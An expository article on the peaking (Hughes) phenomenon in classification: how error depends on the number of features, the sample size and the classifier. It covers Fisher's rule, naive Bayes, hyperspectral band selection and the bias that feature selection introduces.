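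Trunk's curve depends on adding the features from best to worst, so a designer who has no idea which features are best will not see it. The error with all the features does not depend on the order. With 25 examples and 10,000 of Trunk's features, the plug-in rule misclassifies 31.4% of new objects whether the designer added the features from best to worst, at random or all at once. The dip is the artificial part of the example, because it requires knowing where to stop. Estimating thousands of nearly useless means does the same harm in any order.

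Duin thought no classifier could rule out peaking completely, because a weak feature can always look good by chance in a single training set.

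## How the turning point depends on the classifier

Trunk's rule estimates only the class means. A classifier that also learns how the features vary together must estimate far more from the same examples, so its error usually starts to rise with fewer features. For normally distributed classes, a short formula gives the turning point of the best-known classifier of this kind. For most other classifiers, the evidence comes from simulation.

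A covariance matrix describes how features vary within a class. It is a square table that holds the variance of each feature on its diagonal and, for every pair of features, a number for how strongly the two vary together. With $d$ features it has $d(d+1)/2$ different entries. Four common classifiers for normally distributed classes differ in how much of this table they estimate:

- The nearest-mean rule ignores it and estimates only $d$ means per class.
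- The independence rule, or naive Bayes for normal features, adds one variance per feature and treats all correlations as zero.
- Fisher's linear rule, also called linear discriminant analysis, estimates one full matrix that both classes share.
- The quadratic rule estimates a separate full matrix for each class.

| Numbers to estimate for two classes | 10 features | 40 features | 100 features |
|---|---|---|---|
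| Nearest mean | 20 | 80 | 200 |
| Independence rule | 30 | 120 | 300 |
| Fisher's rule | 75 | 900 | 5,250 |
| Quadratic rule | 130 | 1,720 | 10,300 |

Fisher's rule and the quadratic rule need the inverse of a covariance matrix, which exists only when there are enough examples. With two classes of 25 examples each, the quadratic rule can use at most 24 features and Fisher's rule at most 48.

### The price of an estimated covariance matrix

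Suppose two equally common classes share a covariance matrix and supply $N$ training examples each. Let $\delta$ be the distance between their means, measured in within-class standard deviations and corrected for correlation. The Bayes error is $\Phi(-\delta/2)$. Raudys (1998), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality and Small Sample Properties of Classifiers*, gives a large-sample approximation to the expected error of Fisher's rule:

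$$\bar\varepsilon\approx\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\delta}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt{T_1T_2}}\right),\qquad T_1=1+\frac{2d}{\delta^2N},\qquad T_2=1+\frac{d}{2N-d}.$$

$T_1$ accounts for the error in estimating the means. The squared distance between the two estimated means is about $\delta^2+2d/N$, where $\delta^2$ is the true squared distance and $2d/N$ comes from estimation error. With $T_1$ alone, the formula is the same as Trunk's in different notation.

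The factor $T_2 = 2N/(2N-d)$ comes from estimating the covariance matrix. Wang and Jiang (2018), in *On the dimension effect of regularized linear discriminant analysis*, isolate it by assuming that the designer knows the means. The inverse of the estimated matrix is too large on average by a factor of about $T_2$. This scaling alone changes no decisions, because it multiplies every weight by the same number. But the variance of the score grows by a factor of $T_2^3$, while the square of its mean grows by only $T_2^2$, so the ratio of mean to standard deviation shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{T_2}$.

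Three papers support the formula's constants. Wang and Jiang prove that the formula becomes exact as the numbers of features and examples grow in proportion, with fewer features than examples. Krijthe and Loog (2016), in *The Peaking Phenomenon in Semi-supervised Learning*, give the same two terms. For small samples, Jain and Raudys (1992), in *On Training Sample Size and Complexity of Artificial Neural Net Classifier*, quote an exact expected error of 0.219 for $\delta=2$, ten features and 20 examples per class, and the formula also gives 0.219.

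Now let $\delta=2$ and $N=25$, and suppose the first feature carries all the information, so adding more features leaves the Bayes error at 15.9%.

| Features $d$ | Error with known covariance | Error of Fisher's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16.3% | 16.8% |
| 10 | 18.1% | 20.7% |
| 20 | 19.9% | 25.6% |
| 40 | 22.8% | 36.9% |
| 45 | 23.4% | 40.9% |

Estimating the means adds about seven percentage points of error at 40 features, and estimating the covariance matrix adds another fourteen. The second increase comes from inverting the estimated matrix, which gives most weight to the directions in which the features seem to vary least. If every true variance is 1, then with 40 features and 50 examples the estimated variances along different directions range from about 0.01 to 3.6. Fisher's rule divides by these estimates, so it multiplies the noise in the direction with the smallest one by about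 90.

The formula reaches an error of one half at $d=2N$. In the 37steps test of Trunk's data, the error of Fisher's rule spiked at 50 features, the total number of training examples. Fisher's rule has the same problem when the number of features is fixed and the sample size varies. *LCDB 1.1* (2025), a database of learning curves, records a bump in its error where the number of examples is about equal to the number of features. *High Dimensional Binary Classification under Label Shift* (2022) attributes the bump to the unstable inverse combined with the ordinary variance of the estimates, and finds that it occurs however well separated the classes are.

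Unequal class sizes add the bias seen in Chandrasekaran and Jain's example, which has 10 examples of one class and 100 of the other. Wang and Jiang remove this bias by shifting the rule's threshold, which works better than discarding examples. At 1,000 features in that example, the error would be about 5% with a corrected threshold and about 10% after discarding 90 examples from the larger class.

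### Equally good features and correlated ones

If the added features are useless, the error of Fisher's rule rises from the first one. If instead the features are independent and each adds the same amount to $\delta^2$, then $T_1$ stays constant and the error is lowest where $d(2N-d)$ is largest, at $d=N$, which is half the total number of examples. Jain and Raudys give almost the same figure, $N-1$, for features that are about equally informative or that arrive in random order.

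Hua and colleagues tested Fisher's rule on 30 equally strong features, varying the correlation between features. Every feature had mean 0 in one class and mean 1 in the other. They set the common variance so that ten uncorrelated features would give a Bayes error of 5%. The best number of features fell sharply as correlation rose, and the formula reproduces their results closely.

| Correlation between features | Total examples | Best number in simulation | Best number by the formula |
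|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 within groups of six | 30 | 12 | 12 or 13 |
| 0.125 within groups of six | 50 | 19 | 20 |
| 0.5 between all pairs | 30 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.5 between all pairs | 50 | 4 | 4 |

For uncorrelated features, Hua and colleagues give the optimal number as "around $n-1$", where $n$ is the total number of examples. This cannot be right as stated, because 30 examples would mean 29 features, and the estimated matrix has no inverse beyond 28. The formula gives 15. Hua and colleagues cite a 1978 paper by Jain and Waller for their figure. The most likely explanation for the error is that $n$ in the original result is the number of examples per class, as it is in Jain and Raudys.

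Correlation changes the best number of features because correlated features carry overlapping information. When every pair has a correlation of 0.5, the Bayes error is 26.2% with three features and 23.5% with all 30. The other 27 features can therefore lower the error by only 2.7 percentage points, but each adds a full share of estimation error. In such cases the best number of features grows only as the square root of the sample size, as the best number of cells did in Hughes's calculation.

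The correlation affects the expected error of Fisher's rule only through $\delta$. Two problems with the same $\delta$, $d$ and $N$ have the same expected error, however their features are correlated.

### How much a group of features must add

Real features usually lie between useless and equally good. For a designer who knows the covariance matrix, so that only $T_1$ matters, the formula shows how much a new group must contribute. Suppose $k$ new features raise the squared distance from $\delta^2$ to $\delta^2+g$. The expected error falls exactly when

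$$k<\frac{Ng}{2}\left(1+\frac{g}{\delta^2}\right)+\frac{dg}{\delta^2}\left(2+\frac{g}{\delta^2}\right).$$

For a single weak feature this reduces, nearly, to the pay-off rule in Trunk's problem.

With ten features, $\delta=2$ and 25 examples per class, a rule that estimates only the class means benefits from ten more features if they raise $\delta^2$ from 4 to more than about 4.5, which lowers the Bayes error from 15.9% to 14.4%. Fisher's rule must also estimate a larger covariance matrix, so it benefits only if the same ten features raise $\delta^2$ to more than about 5.7, which lowers the Bayes error to 11.6%.

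Because of the terms in $g^2$, adding one feature can raise the error even when adding many like it lowers the error. Suppose each new feature adds 0.05 to $\delta^2$. With a known covariance matrix, the first one raises the error very slightly. After 14 the error is below where it started, at 18.1%, and after 100 it is 14.3%. A designer who stopped at the first increase would miss a reduction of almost four percentage points. The rise is temporary, so it does not count as peaking. With Fisher's rule, each of the same features raises the error until the estimated covariance matrix has no inverse.

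### Classifiers without a formula

The number of parameters a classifier must estimate is a guide to its turning point among classifiers designed for normally distributed classes, but it fails for other classifiers. Hua and colleagues tried their seven classifiers on three kinds of problem. In the first, the best boundary is flat. In the second, one class has twice the variance of the other, so the best boundary is curved. In the third, one class sits between two clusters of the other. They used training sets of 10 to 200 examples, repeated most settings 25,000 times, and tested each trained classifier on 200 new examples.

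The histogram rule divides each feature into two or three intervals and counts the examples in each cell, as Hughes's machine did. In all three problems it performed best with very few features, as expected from Hughes's mechanism.

Support vector machines place the boundary as far as possible from the nearest training examples, while allowing some errors. The linear version showed no peaking up to 30 features, although with correlated features its error rose and then fell again over a range of sample sizes. A version with curved boundaries, built from products of six feature values, peaked only with quite small samples on uncorrelated features. With 30 features there are more than a million such products, yet this classifier tolerated extra features far better than Fisher's rule, which has 525 numbers to estimate. The constraints that training places on a classifier evidently matter as much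 as its flexibility.

The three-nearest-neighbour rule labels an object by a vote of the three closest training examples. When the best boundaries were flat, its accuracy did not peak within 30 features. All 30 features separated the classes equally well, so there were no weak ones to raise the error. In the problem with unequal variances, accuracy did peak, at 9 features with 100 training examples and at 10 with 5,000. The optimum therefore barely grew with the sample, contrary to what one would expect from every formula so far. A classifier that weights the training examples by a bell-shaped function of their distance behaved almost identically.

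A small sample can also greatly increase a classifier's error without producing a peak. Jain and Raudys report simulations of a rule of the bell-shaped kind, with eight features and 400 examples per class. Its error was 81% above the Bayes error when the bell was narrow and 29% above when it was wider. Under similar conditions, the error of Fisher's rule was at most 5% above the Bayes error. The curve turns only if this excess grows fast enough as features are added.

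For a neural network with one hidden layer of $H$ units, Jain and Raudys suggest a rough correction. Each unit draws one segment of the boundary, and only about $N/H$ of the examples per class help place it. A network with eight units and 100 examples per class would learn each segment from about a dozen examples per class. They expect this to hold only for networks with few units, because larger networks reuse the same examples for several segments.

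### Why ignoring correlations can win

The independence rule's assumption is false whenever features are correlated, but the rule avoids most of the error that $T_2$ adds. It therefore beats Fisher's rule when the features are uncorrelated, as the error rates of 22.8% and 36.9% at 40 features suggest. More surprisingly, ignoring correlations can also lower the error when they exist.

Bickel and Levina (2004), in *Some theory for Fisher's linear discriminant function, 'naive Bayes', and some alternatives*, studied it for features that far outnumber examples. They compared the worst error each rule can have over a broad family of normal problems with at least a given $\delta$. As the ratio of features to examples grows without limit, the worst error of Fisher's rule (with a pseudo-inverse in place of the missing inverse) tends to one half. The independence rule keeps a bound below one half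 as long as the logarithm of the number of features is small compared with the number of examples:

$$\text{worst error}\to\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\sqrt K}{1+K}\,\delta\right).$$

Here $K$ measures how strongly the features can be correlated. It is the largest possible ratio between the variances along any two directions in feature space, after each feature is rescaled to variance 1. Without correlation, $K=1$ and the bound equals the Bayes error. If the Bayes error is 10%, the bound is 17% for $K=5$ and 33% for $K=30$.

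Bickel and Levina estimated $K$ at about 30 for leukaemia data on which the independence rule did much better than Fisher's. They took this estimate as a sign that the rule should perform reasonably well. But a 33% bound on the error is weak, and they acknowledge that nobody can estimate $K$ reliably from so few examples. The rule more likely did well on those data because the problem was far from the worst case.

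Two examples by Raudys show how much the cases can differ. Both have 100 features with variance 1, a Bayes error of 3% and the same correlation between every pair of features. With 200 training examples per class, Fisher's rule has an error of 5.77% in both. In the first, the correlation is slightly negative ($-0.0101$), which makes the sum of all the features nearly constant within a class, and the classes differ only in that sum. The nearest-mean rule ignores correlations, so it makes no use of this stability. The tiny differences in the means are swamped by noise in the other 99 directions, and the rule's error at the same sample size is 49.7%.

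In the second example the correlation is 0.3, and the means differ by about two standard deviations on every feature. The nearest-mean rule has an error of 3.18% with only five examples per class. $K$ is about 44, so the bound on the error is 29%. Bickel and Levina use equal positive correlation as an example of a structure that can ruin the independence rule as features are added. This happens only if the class means differ in an unfavorable direction, and in Raudys's example they differ in the most favorable one.

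Ignoring correlations does not remove the error that comes from estimating the class means. Fan and Fan showed that the independence rule can do no better than guessing when this noise accumulates over many features. Their result is compatible with Bickel and Levina's guarantee because the assumptions differ. Bickel and Levina require the class means to fade along the list of features at a known minimum rate, and their rule shrinks the estimated means accordingly, much as the weights did in Trunk's problem. Fan and Fan use plain sample averages and do not assume fading. When features are correlated, their criterion for choosing how many to keep also divides by the largest variance along any direction among the kept features. This variance grows as features are added, so correlation makes the method stop earlier.

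Regularised discriminant analysis is a compromise between estimating all the correlations and ignoring them. It adds a constant to every estimated variance before inverting the covariance matrix, so that no direction has an implausibly small variance. In the example with 40 features, where the true variances are 1 and the features are uncorrelated, Wang and Jiang's formulas give an error of about 30% after adding 0.1 and about 24% after adding 1, compared with 36.9% for Fisher's rule. They also simulated correlated features, with 200 examples and a Bayes error of 10%. As the correlation strengthened, the error of Fisher's rule hardly changed, while that of the independence rule rose steadily. The regularised rule was less sensitive to correlation than the independence rule.

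Weihs and Kassner (2018), in *Classification Method Performance in High Dimensions*, compared classifiers using 12 training examples and up to 1,980 features. The features came in independent blocks, all of them informative, so the Bayes error fell towards zero as features were added. When no features were correlated, the independence rule, the nearest-neighbour rule and the linear support vector machine reached almost zero error in nearly every setting. Fisher's rule did so only when the classes were equally common and each feature was strong. When features within blocks were correlated, even the simpler rules often failed. Across all settings and classifiers, the error ended near the share of the smaller class in 40% of cases, about the same as always predicting the larger class.

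### Rules of thumb for the number of examples

The rule of ten training examples per class for each feature, much too strict for Trunk's problem, makes more sense for Fisher's rule. Jain and Raudys tabulate the cost of different ratios:

| Examples per class for each feature | Error when the Bayes error is 20% | Error when the Bayes error is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 26.4% | 2.6% |
| 5 | 22.6% | 1.45% |
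| 10 | 21.4% | 1.2% |

These figures are for eight features, but those for three and five are almost the same. The ratio of examples to features matters much more than either number alone, and Viering and Loog find the same in several theoretical studies. Ten examples per feature is therefore a sensible target for a designer who has already chosen the features and wants Fisher's rule to come close to the Bayes error for those features. When its assumptions hold and the Bayes error is 10%, the nearest-mean rule comes as close with fewer than four examples per class for each feature.

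The rule can be as poor a guide to the number of features here as it was in Trunk's problem. In Hua and colleagues' problem with uncorrelated features and 15 examples per class, it would allow only one feature, and Fisher's rule would then have an error of about 31%. With 15 features the error is about 9%, the lowest for any number of features, though still far above the Bayes error of 2%. The designer should accept this large excess error because the added features lower the total error. If only the first feature carries information, however, one feature is the right number.

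Bounds from general learning theory require many more training examples. Jain and Raudys apply a bound that holds for any distribution to a small network with two inputs and three hidden units. The bound requires 10,523 examples to guarantee, with 50% confidence, a true error of at most 15% when the training error is 5%. In their own simulations, a network of that size reached a true error of 6% with 80 examples. This bound, like the worst-case bound for Hughes's cells, is almost useless for deciding how many features to measure.

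Hua and colleagues advise against applying any rule of thumb from one classifier or distribution to another. They published 540 plots of error against number of features and sample size, and suggest that designers use the one that best matches their data, even if the match is crude. Because a crude match can easily lead to too many features, they recommend a classifier that tolerates surplus features, such as the curved support vector machine, over one that needs the right number, such as Fisher's rule.

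## What happens with real data, where features must be ranked from the same sample

Nearly all the curves so far came from formulas or simulations, where the quality of each feature was known. A designer with real data usually has to use the same labeled sample both to rank the features and to train the classifier. This makes the resulting curves harder to interpret, and some of their peaks are artifacts.

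The earliest examples date from around 1970, and Duin describes two of them on 37steps. In 1969 Ullmann studied machine recognition of characters using n-tuples, which are fixed groups of points in the image. The pattern of black and white at each group of points is a feature. Accuracy eventually fell as the number of n-tuples grew, but more training samples fixed this.

In 1971 De Dombal published a similar curve for doctors, who had to choose between four diseases after hearing 2, 4 and so on up to 16 symptoms. Their accuracy rose and then fell. This is not evidence about estimation from training data, although Duin presents it as the same paradox in human decisions. The doctors had learned about the diseases before the experiment, which did not vary how many cases they had learned from. Even a doctor who knew every probability exactly might lose track when combining sixteen findings, while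 a computer can combine them easily. If estimation caused the decline, it would begin at a larger number of symptoms for doctors who had seen more cases, much as Ullmann's results improved with more training samples.

### Surplus features in small samples

The sonar experiment on 37steps is a better test. The average error fell until about 15 features and then rose. The data consist of 208 recordings in two classes, and each recording has 60 features. In each of 50 repetitions, Duin drew ten training objects per class and tested the one-nearest-neighbour rule on the other 188.

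Duin then asked whether a designer with only the 20 training objects could have found the turning point. He used leave-one-out estimates, training on 19 objects, testing on the remaining one, and repeating this for each object. The estimated error was slightly too high, because the class of the left-out object always has nine training objects while the other has ten, but it also fell and then rose. Duin concluded that a designer could use this procedure to find the best number of features. However, his curve was an average over 50 training sets. A designer has only one set, and the minimum of its curve could be far from 15 features.

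Other experiments add features that are certain to be useless. Arevalillo and Navarro (2011), in *A new method for identifying bivariate differential expression*, were interested in pairs of genes that separate two classes only when taken together. They simulated four such patterns, with 40 examples per class. In one of them, each class occupies two opposite quarters of a square, so neither coordinate alone gives any information about the class. They then added between 1 and 100 features of pure noise and trained four classifiers:

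- AdaBoost, which combines many simple rules;
- a random forest, which averages many decision trees;
- a support vector machine with a quadratic boundary;
- the quadratic rule.

Under tenfold cross-validation, which splits the data into ten parts and tests on each part after training on the other nine, the estimated error rose as noise features accumulated. In a further comparison on the four-quarters pattern, more than a dozen classifiers all did badly once there were 20 features.

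Ranking features one at a time would discard both members of such a pair. Testing every pair among 2,000 features would take 1,999,000 training runs. Arevalillo and Navarro found that the quadratic rule can still detect a good pair among about ten features, so they divide the features into blocks of five and train on every pair of blocks. This takes 79,800 runs, and only the best blocks need a closer search.

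Astronomers found the same weakness with real measurements. In *Rapid, Machine-Learned Resource Allocation*, Morgan, Long and colleagues (2011) wanted to decide which gamma-ray bursts to observe with a large telescope before they fade. They trained a random forest on 12 features from the Swift satellite for 135 bursts of known distance, only 18 of which were in the very distant class they were looking for. Following up the top 20% of bursts in the forest's ranking would catch about 56% of the distant ones.

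They then added random numbers as extra features and repeated the tenfold cross-validation 100 times, with new random numbers each time. Even a few useless features noticeably lowered the share of distant bursts that the classifier caught. This surprised them because random forests have a reputation for resisting overfitting, which means fitting chance patterns in the training data. They explained that "resistance to overfitting is different from signal being drowned in noise". With so few distant bursts, some random features will match the classes by chance, and the trees will use them.

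The experiment shows that useless features can make a random forest perform worse, but it doesn't show that real measurements do the same. When Morgan and colleagues removed their own 12 features one at a time, performance mostly stayed the same or got slightly worse. They had chosen 12 because early tests with more features had gone badly, so the set already reflected some selection.

### Hyperspectral images

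The name "Hughes phenomenon" is most common in hyperspectral imaging. An ordinary camera records three broad bands of colour, while a hyperspectral one records hundreds of narrow, adjacent bands, many in the infrared. Each pixel is an object, each band is a feature, and the class is the material or type of ground. Hong, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *Hyperspectral Imaging* that about 62% of the field's studies from 2015 to 2025 were about classification. Labels are scarce because someone has to inspect the site around the time of the flight, or an experienced analyst has to judge the spectra.

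Shahshahani and Landgrebe (1994), in *The Effect of Unlabeled Samples in Reducing the Small Sample Size Problem*, measured a feature curve under these conditions. They used an image of Indiana farmland from the airborne sensor AVIRIS, with four classes: bare soil, wheat, soybean and corn. They took every fifth of the 210 bands, ranked these by how well each separated the classes, and added them in that order up to 18. They trained the nearest-mean rule and the quadratic rule on randomly drawn pixels, tested them on the rest, and averaged the results over ten repetitions.

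With 100 training pixels per class, the quadratic rule did better than the nearest-mean rule, especially with many bands. With 20 per class, the nearest-mean rule did about as well as before, but the quadratic rule's error reached its minimum of 5.42% at seven bands and then rose. The quadratic rule requires estimating 35 numbers per class with seven bands and 189 with 18 bands, which is hard to do accurately from 20 pixels.

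This curve comes from real data and shows error rising, but two details weaken it as evidence. Shahshahani and Landgrebe ranked the bands before they drew the training pixels, apparently using all 2,470 labelled pixels, and a designer with only 80 would have had a worse ranking. They also corrected graphs from their 1993 conference paper, in which accuracy fell too steeply at the right-hand end, so that "the Hughes phenomenon was exaggerated".

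### How unlabelled pixels delay the rise

An image contains many thousands of pixels without labels, and Shahshahani and Landgrebe used them to improve the estimates. Their argument starts from an approximation to the expected error. For a classifier with a single parameter $\theta$, it is

$$\bar\varepsilon\approx\varepsilon^*+\tfrac12\,\varepsilon''(\theta)\,\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta),$$

where $\varepsilon''(\theta)$ measures how sharply the error curves upwards around the true parameter value. There is no term for the slope because the error is smallest at the true value. With many parameters, a matrix version of the same product takes its place, and each added parameter tends to make it larger. The excess error therefore shrinks if the estimates vary less from sample to sample.

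In large samples, the variance of a good estimate is about one divided by the information in the data, and the information from independent observations adds up. If the labelled pixels supply 20 units of information and the unlabelled ones 30, the variance falls from 1/20 to 1/50, and the excess error falls by 60%. An unlabelled pixel supplies nearly as much information as a labelled one when the classes are far apart, because its class is then almost certain. It supplies less when the classes overlap.

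To extract this information, they used the expectation-maximization algorithm, which alternates between guessing the classes and updating the estimates:

1. Estimate the mean and covariance matrix of each class from the labelled pixels.
2. For each unlabelled pixel, calculate the probability of each class under the current estimates.
3. Recalculate the estimates, counting each unlabelled pixel as a fractional member of every class. A pixel that is 90% likely to be wheat counts as 0.9 of a wheat pixel.
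4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates settle.

For class $i$, with $N_i$ labelled pixels $z_{ik}$, the new mean is

$$\mu_i=\frac{\sum_k w_{ik}\,x_k+\sum_k z_{ik}}{\sum_k w_{ik}+N_i},$$

where $w_{ik}$ is the probability that the unlabelled pixel $x_k$ belongs to class $i$. The unlabelled pixels also show how common each class is in the scene. The labelled ones cannot show this, because the analyst collects them separately for each class.

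| Training pixels | Bands at the lowest error | Lowest error |
|---|---|---|
| 20 labelled per class | 7 | 5.42% |
| The same and 500 unlabelled | 13 | 3.11% |
| The same and 1,000 unlabelled | 16 | 3.78% |

The unlabelled pixels moved the turning point to the right and lowered the minimum error, as the theory predicts. The theory does not predict two other results. The minimum was higher with 1,000 unlabelled pixels than with 500, and labelled pixels alone did slightly better when there were few bands. Shahshahani and Landgrebe attribute the losses with few bands to the mismatch between the model and the real scene. An image contains pixels on field boundaries, pixels that mix several materials and pixels from unlisted classes, and the algorithm has to assign all of them to the four classes. They recommend training on the labelled pixels first and adding unlabelled ones only if the result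 is unsatisfactory.

In another test, the 20 labelled pixels of each class were neighbours in the image, as they often are in practice. A map of how well each pixel fitted its assigned class was bright only near the training fields. When the algorithm also used unlabelled pixels, the map became brighter elsewhere. This is weak evidence of better classification, because the algorithm adjusts the classes to fit those pixels, which would brighten the map even if some assignments were wrong.

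### Newer classifiers on hyperspectral data

Support vector machines later became popular in the field, partly because some researchers claimed they were insensitive to the number of features. Pal and Foody (2010) tested this claim on two hyperspectral data sets in *Feature selection for classification of hyperspectral data by SVM*. They found that accuracy did depend on the number of features and could decline by a statistically significant amount as features were added.

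Many recent papers cite the effect without measuring it. *Correlation-Based Band Selection for Hyperspectral Image Classification* (2025) gives the "curse of dimensionality or Hughes phenomenon" as a reason for reducing the number of bands. *AI-Driven HSI* (2025), a review, describes the drop in accuracy as bands are added as an established problem that band selection addresses. Such statements show that researchers widely accept the effect, but they are not evidence that it occurs in the classifiers now in use.

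The most careful recent measurement is by El-Hajri, Karrakchou and Mousist (2026), in *Adaptive Band Selection for Hyperspectral Classification with Spatially Disjoint Evaluation*. They trained a U-Net, a neural network that processes a small patch of the image around each pixel, on scenes of the University of Pavia in 103 bands and Houston in 144. Their method chose about 20 bands, and they then trained a new network on only those bands. As a control, they drew the same number of bands at random. The table gives the accuracy and its standard deviation over five runs.

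| Scene | All bands | About 20 chosen bands | About 20 random bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pavia | 67.1% ± 7.1 | 69.4% ± 6.6 | 67.6% ± 4.9 |
| Houston | 84.9% ± 1.3 | 86.2% ± 1.6 | 85.7% ± 0.7 |

The random bands are the most informative control, because skill or luck in selection doesn't affect them. They beat the full set by only 0.5 points at Pavia and 0.7 at Houston, less than the variation between runs in either scene. Dropping four fifths of the bands at random therefore did not reduce accuracy, which suggests that the bands are highly redundant, but keeping them did little measurable harm either. The chosen bands gained one or two points more. At Pavia they beat the other selection methods in all five runs, so that gain is probably not just luck. On the left-hand side of the curve, accuracy on the validation pixels eventually fell as El-Hajri and colleagues forced the network to use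 fewer and fewer bands.

They also showed that measured accuracy depends heavily on how the test pixels are chosen. Neighbouring pixels have nearly the same spectrum, and the patches around them overlap, so assigning pixels at random to training and testing makes many test pixels almost copies of training pixels. At Pavia, random assignment raised the accuracy by 30.56 points compared with test areas separated from the training areas by a buffer. A classifier that only has to recognise near-copies probably loses little accuracy from extra bands, so random assignment may also hide a rise in error as bands are added.

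In *Band-Selection Stability and Semantic Segmentation Performance*, Li, Shah and colleagues (2026) used street scenes with 128 bands and 19 classes, taken for research on self-driving cars. They trained three deep networks on between 3 and 13 bands, chosen by six different methods, and compared them with the same networks trained on all 128. They measured the overlap between the predicted and true areas of each class, averaged over classes. With nine bands, the average over the six methods was within about 0.1 point of the result for all bands. There was no steady trend between 3 and 13 bands. Using fewer bands mainly improved speed. The part of the network that reads the input ran about 19 to 22 times faster with nine bands than with 128.

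Their largest gain over the full set of bands was 2.01 points, for one network with seven bands. They measured all 36 combinations of method and band count for that network on the same validation images, so this gain is probably partly luck. Averaged over all networks and band counts, the best method gained only 0.34 points.

Li and colleagues also repeated each selection on ten different samples of pixels. One method chose such different bands each time that some pairs of selections overlapped hardly more than random ones. Networks using its bands still did slightly better than networks using all bands. Another method was fairly consistent but gave the worst results. Adjacent bands carry almost the same information, so many different subsets work about equally well, and choosing the same bands each time doesn't prove they are the best.

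Two other results differ on whether reducing the number of features helps. In *Explainability-Driven Dimensionality Reduction for Hyperspectral Imaging* (2025), two convolutional networks did worse with 15, 30 or 50 selected bands than with the full spectrum. Accuracy grew with the number of bands, though only slightly after 30. Hong and colleagues applied a simple nearest-neighbour rule to an urban scene and got about 91% accuracy both on the original bands and on a few principal components, which are weighted sums of bands that capture most of the variation. Using weighted sums ordered by signal-to-noise ratio instead removed noisy directions and raised accuracy to about 96%. But they drew the training pixels at random from the scene, so the accuracies may be too high.

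None of these measurements on deep networks shows a large loss from using every band, but they do not rule out peaking with very few labels. The Houston scene has 2,832 labelled training pixels, while Shahshahani and Landgrebe had 80. Neither El-Hajri and colleagues nor Li and colleagues varied the number of training pixels, which would test this directly.

### The cost of choosing features

When a designer ranks the features with the training labels, the ranking also depends on the sample. Dougherty, Hua and Sima (2009), in *Performance of Feature Selection Methods*, therefore treat selection as part of training. Mistakes in selection add to the excess error, as do mistakes in estimating the classifier's parameters.

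Suppose a designer has 20 labelled objects and 1,000 yes-or-no features. Twenty of the features each match the class of 70% of all objects, and the other 980 are coin flips. The designer keeps every feature that matches the labels on at least 16 of the 20 objects, or contradicts them on at least 16. A useful feature has a 24% chance of passing this test, and a random one has a 1.2% chance. On average, about five useful features and nearly twelve worthless ones pass.

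A majority vote among eleven of the worthless features that survived selection classifies the same 20 objects correctly about 99% of the time, but new objects only half the time. A leave-one-out test would not expose the problem if the designer ran it only after choosing the features, because each object left out had already helped to choose them.

Dougherty and colleagues measured how far selection falls short on real patients. They used the activity of 70 genes in tumours from 295 women with breast cancer, divided into good and poor prognosis. For each of 200 random samples of 50 patients, they used a search procedure to choose five genes for Fisher's rule, then tested the rule on the other patients. They compared its error with that of the best of the roughly 12 million possible sets of five genes, which they had found using the full data. The correlation between the two errors was 0.02.

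The low correlation means that a researcher who finds a poor set of genes in a small sample cannot conclude that no good set exists. In simulations with 500 features, doubling the sample from 50 to 100 examples raised the correlation only from 0.35 to 0.56.

Selection also changes the shape of the feature curve. When the order of the features is fixed, each larger set contains the smaller ones, but a search procedure may choose five features and then a completely different six. Dougherty and colleagues simulated 60 examples with 60 useful features and 1,140 useless ones. The curves commonly fell and then rose, sloped gently, or levelled off, depending on the classifier, the selection method and the problem. They concluded that it is unsafe to apply results on peaking for ordered features to features that a designer has to search for.

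### An optimum that vanishes on new data

Selection can also produce a false peak. Reunanen (2004), in *A Pitfall in Determining the Optimal Feature Subset Size*, showed this with the waveform data, a standard test set with 40 features. He used 1,000 examples to search for good subsets and kept 4,000 for testing. He searched by forward selection, which starts with no features and repeatedly adds the one that gives the highest accuracy together with those already chosen. He measured accuracy by leave-one-out cross-validation with the nearest-neighbour rule.

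The resulting curve had a textbook peak. Accuracy was highest with 12 features, at over 79%, and fell to about 74% with all 40. On the 4,000 new examples, however, the peak disappeared, and the 12 features were 2.4 percentage points less accurate than all 40.

The accuracies for 12 and 40 features on the search data are not comparable. Only one set contains all 40 features, so its estimate is not inflated by selection. To reach 12 features, forward selection compared 414 subsets and kept the winner at each step, and each winner owed part of its score to chance. With 20 features there are about 138 billion possible subsets, so the potential for lucky scores is greatest in the middle of the curve. Estimates that are too high in the middle and accurate at the end make accuracy appear to rise and then fall, as in the Hughes phenomenon.

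Smaller samples make the illusion stronger. Over ten repetitions with about 62 examples, the chosen subset seemed to beat the full set by 22 points on average, but by only 5 points with 1,000 examples. On new data, the average difference was never more than about 3 points in either direction. Reunanen found the same pattern with nine other data sets, including the sonar recordings. With 105 sonar examples, the subset chosen by leave-one-out seemed 13 points better than the full set, but on new recordings the average difference was about 2 points, well within the variation between runs.

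Reunanen found that selection sometimes helped. On the waveform data, a neural network with 50 hidden units gained about 10 points on new examples, though the estimate from the search was 16. The nearest-neighbour rule gained 14 points on a collection of spam and other emails. Most of that gain came from discarding one feature, whose much wider range of values made it dominate the distances between emails. When Reunanen rescaled all the features to the same variance, selection no longer gave a gain of that size, so a designer could have fixed the problem by rescaling and kept every feature.

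Reunanen's result casts doubt on any published peak where the same labels were used to choose the features and plot the accuracy. It doesn't undermine Duin's sonar curve, because Duin measured the error on recordings outside the training set and did not use a search like Reunanen's.

### Selecting features without fooling oneself

Reunanen's remedy is an independent test set or, if data are scarce, an outer loop of cross-validation around the whole selection procedure. With ten parts it works as follows:

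1. Divide the labelled objects into ten parts and put one aside.
2. Using only the other nine parts, rank or search the features and choose how many to keep. If this choice relies on cross-validation, repeat the ranking inside each of its rounds as well.
3. Train the classifier on the nine parts with the chosen features, and train a second one on the same parts with all the features.
4. Test both on the part set aside.
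5. Repeat with each of the other parts set aside in turn, and average the results.

The difference between the two averages shows whether selection helps. The outer results must not influence any choice. If a designer plots them against the number of features and reports the lowest error, the bias returns, though in a milder form because there are far fewer candidates than in a full search. In images, each part should be a separate area with a buffer around it, or the test will include near-copies of the training pixels.

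Different rounds will often choose different features, so the average describes the selection procedure, not any one subset. For the final classifier, the designer runs the same procedure once more on all the labelled objects. The procedure can take a lot of computation. Forward selection among 40 features compares 820 subsets if it runs to the end, so ten inner and ten outer rounds require 82,000 training runs.

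The outer loop removes the bias but leaves the random variation. Cross-validation estimates vary widely in small samples, and Dougherty and colleagues warn that feature selection makes this worse. They recommend keeping feature sets small when examples are few. They also suggest reporting several sets that perform well instead of just one, since some of them will probably be good even if the apparent best is not.

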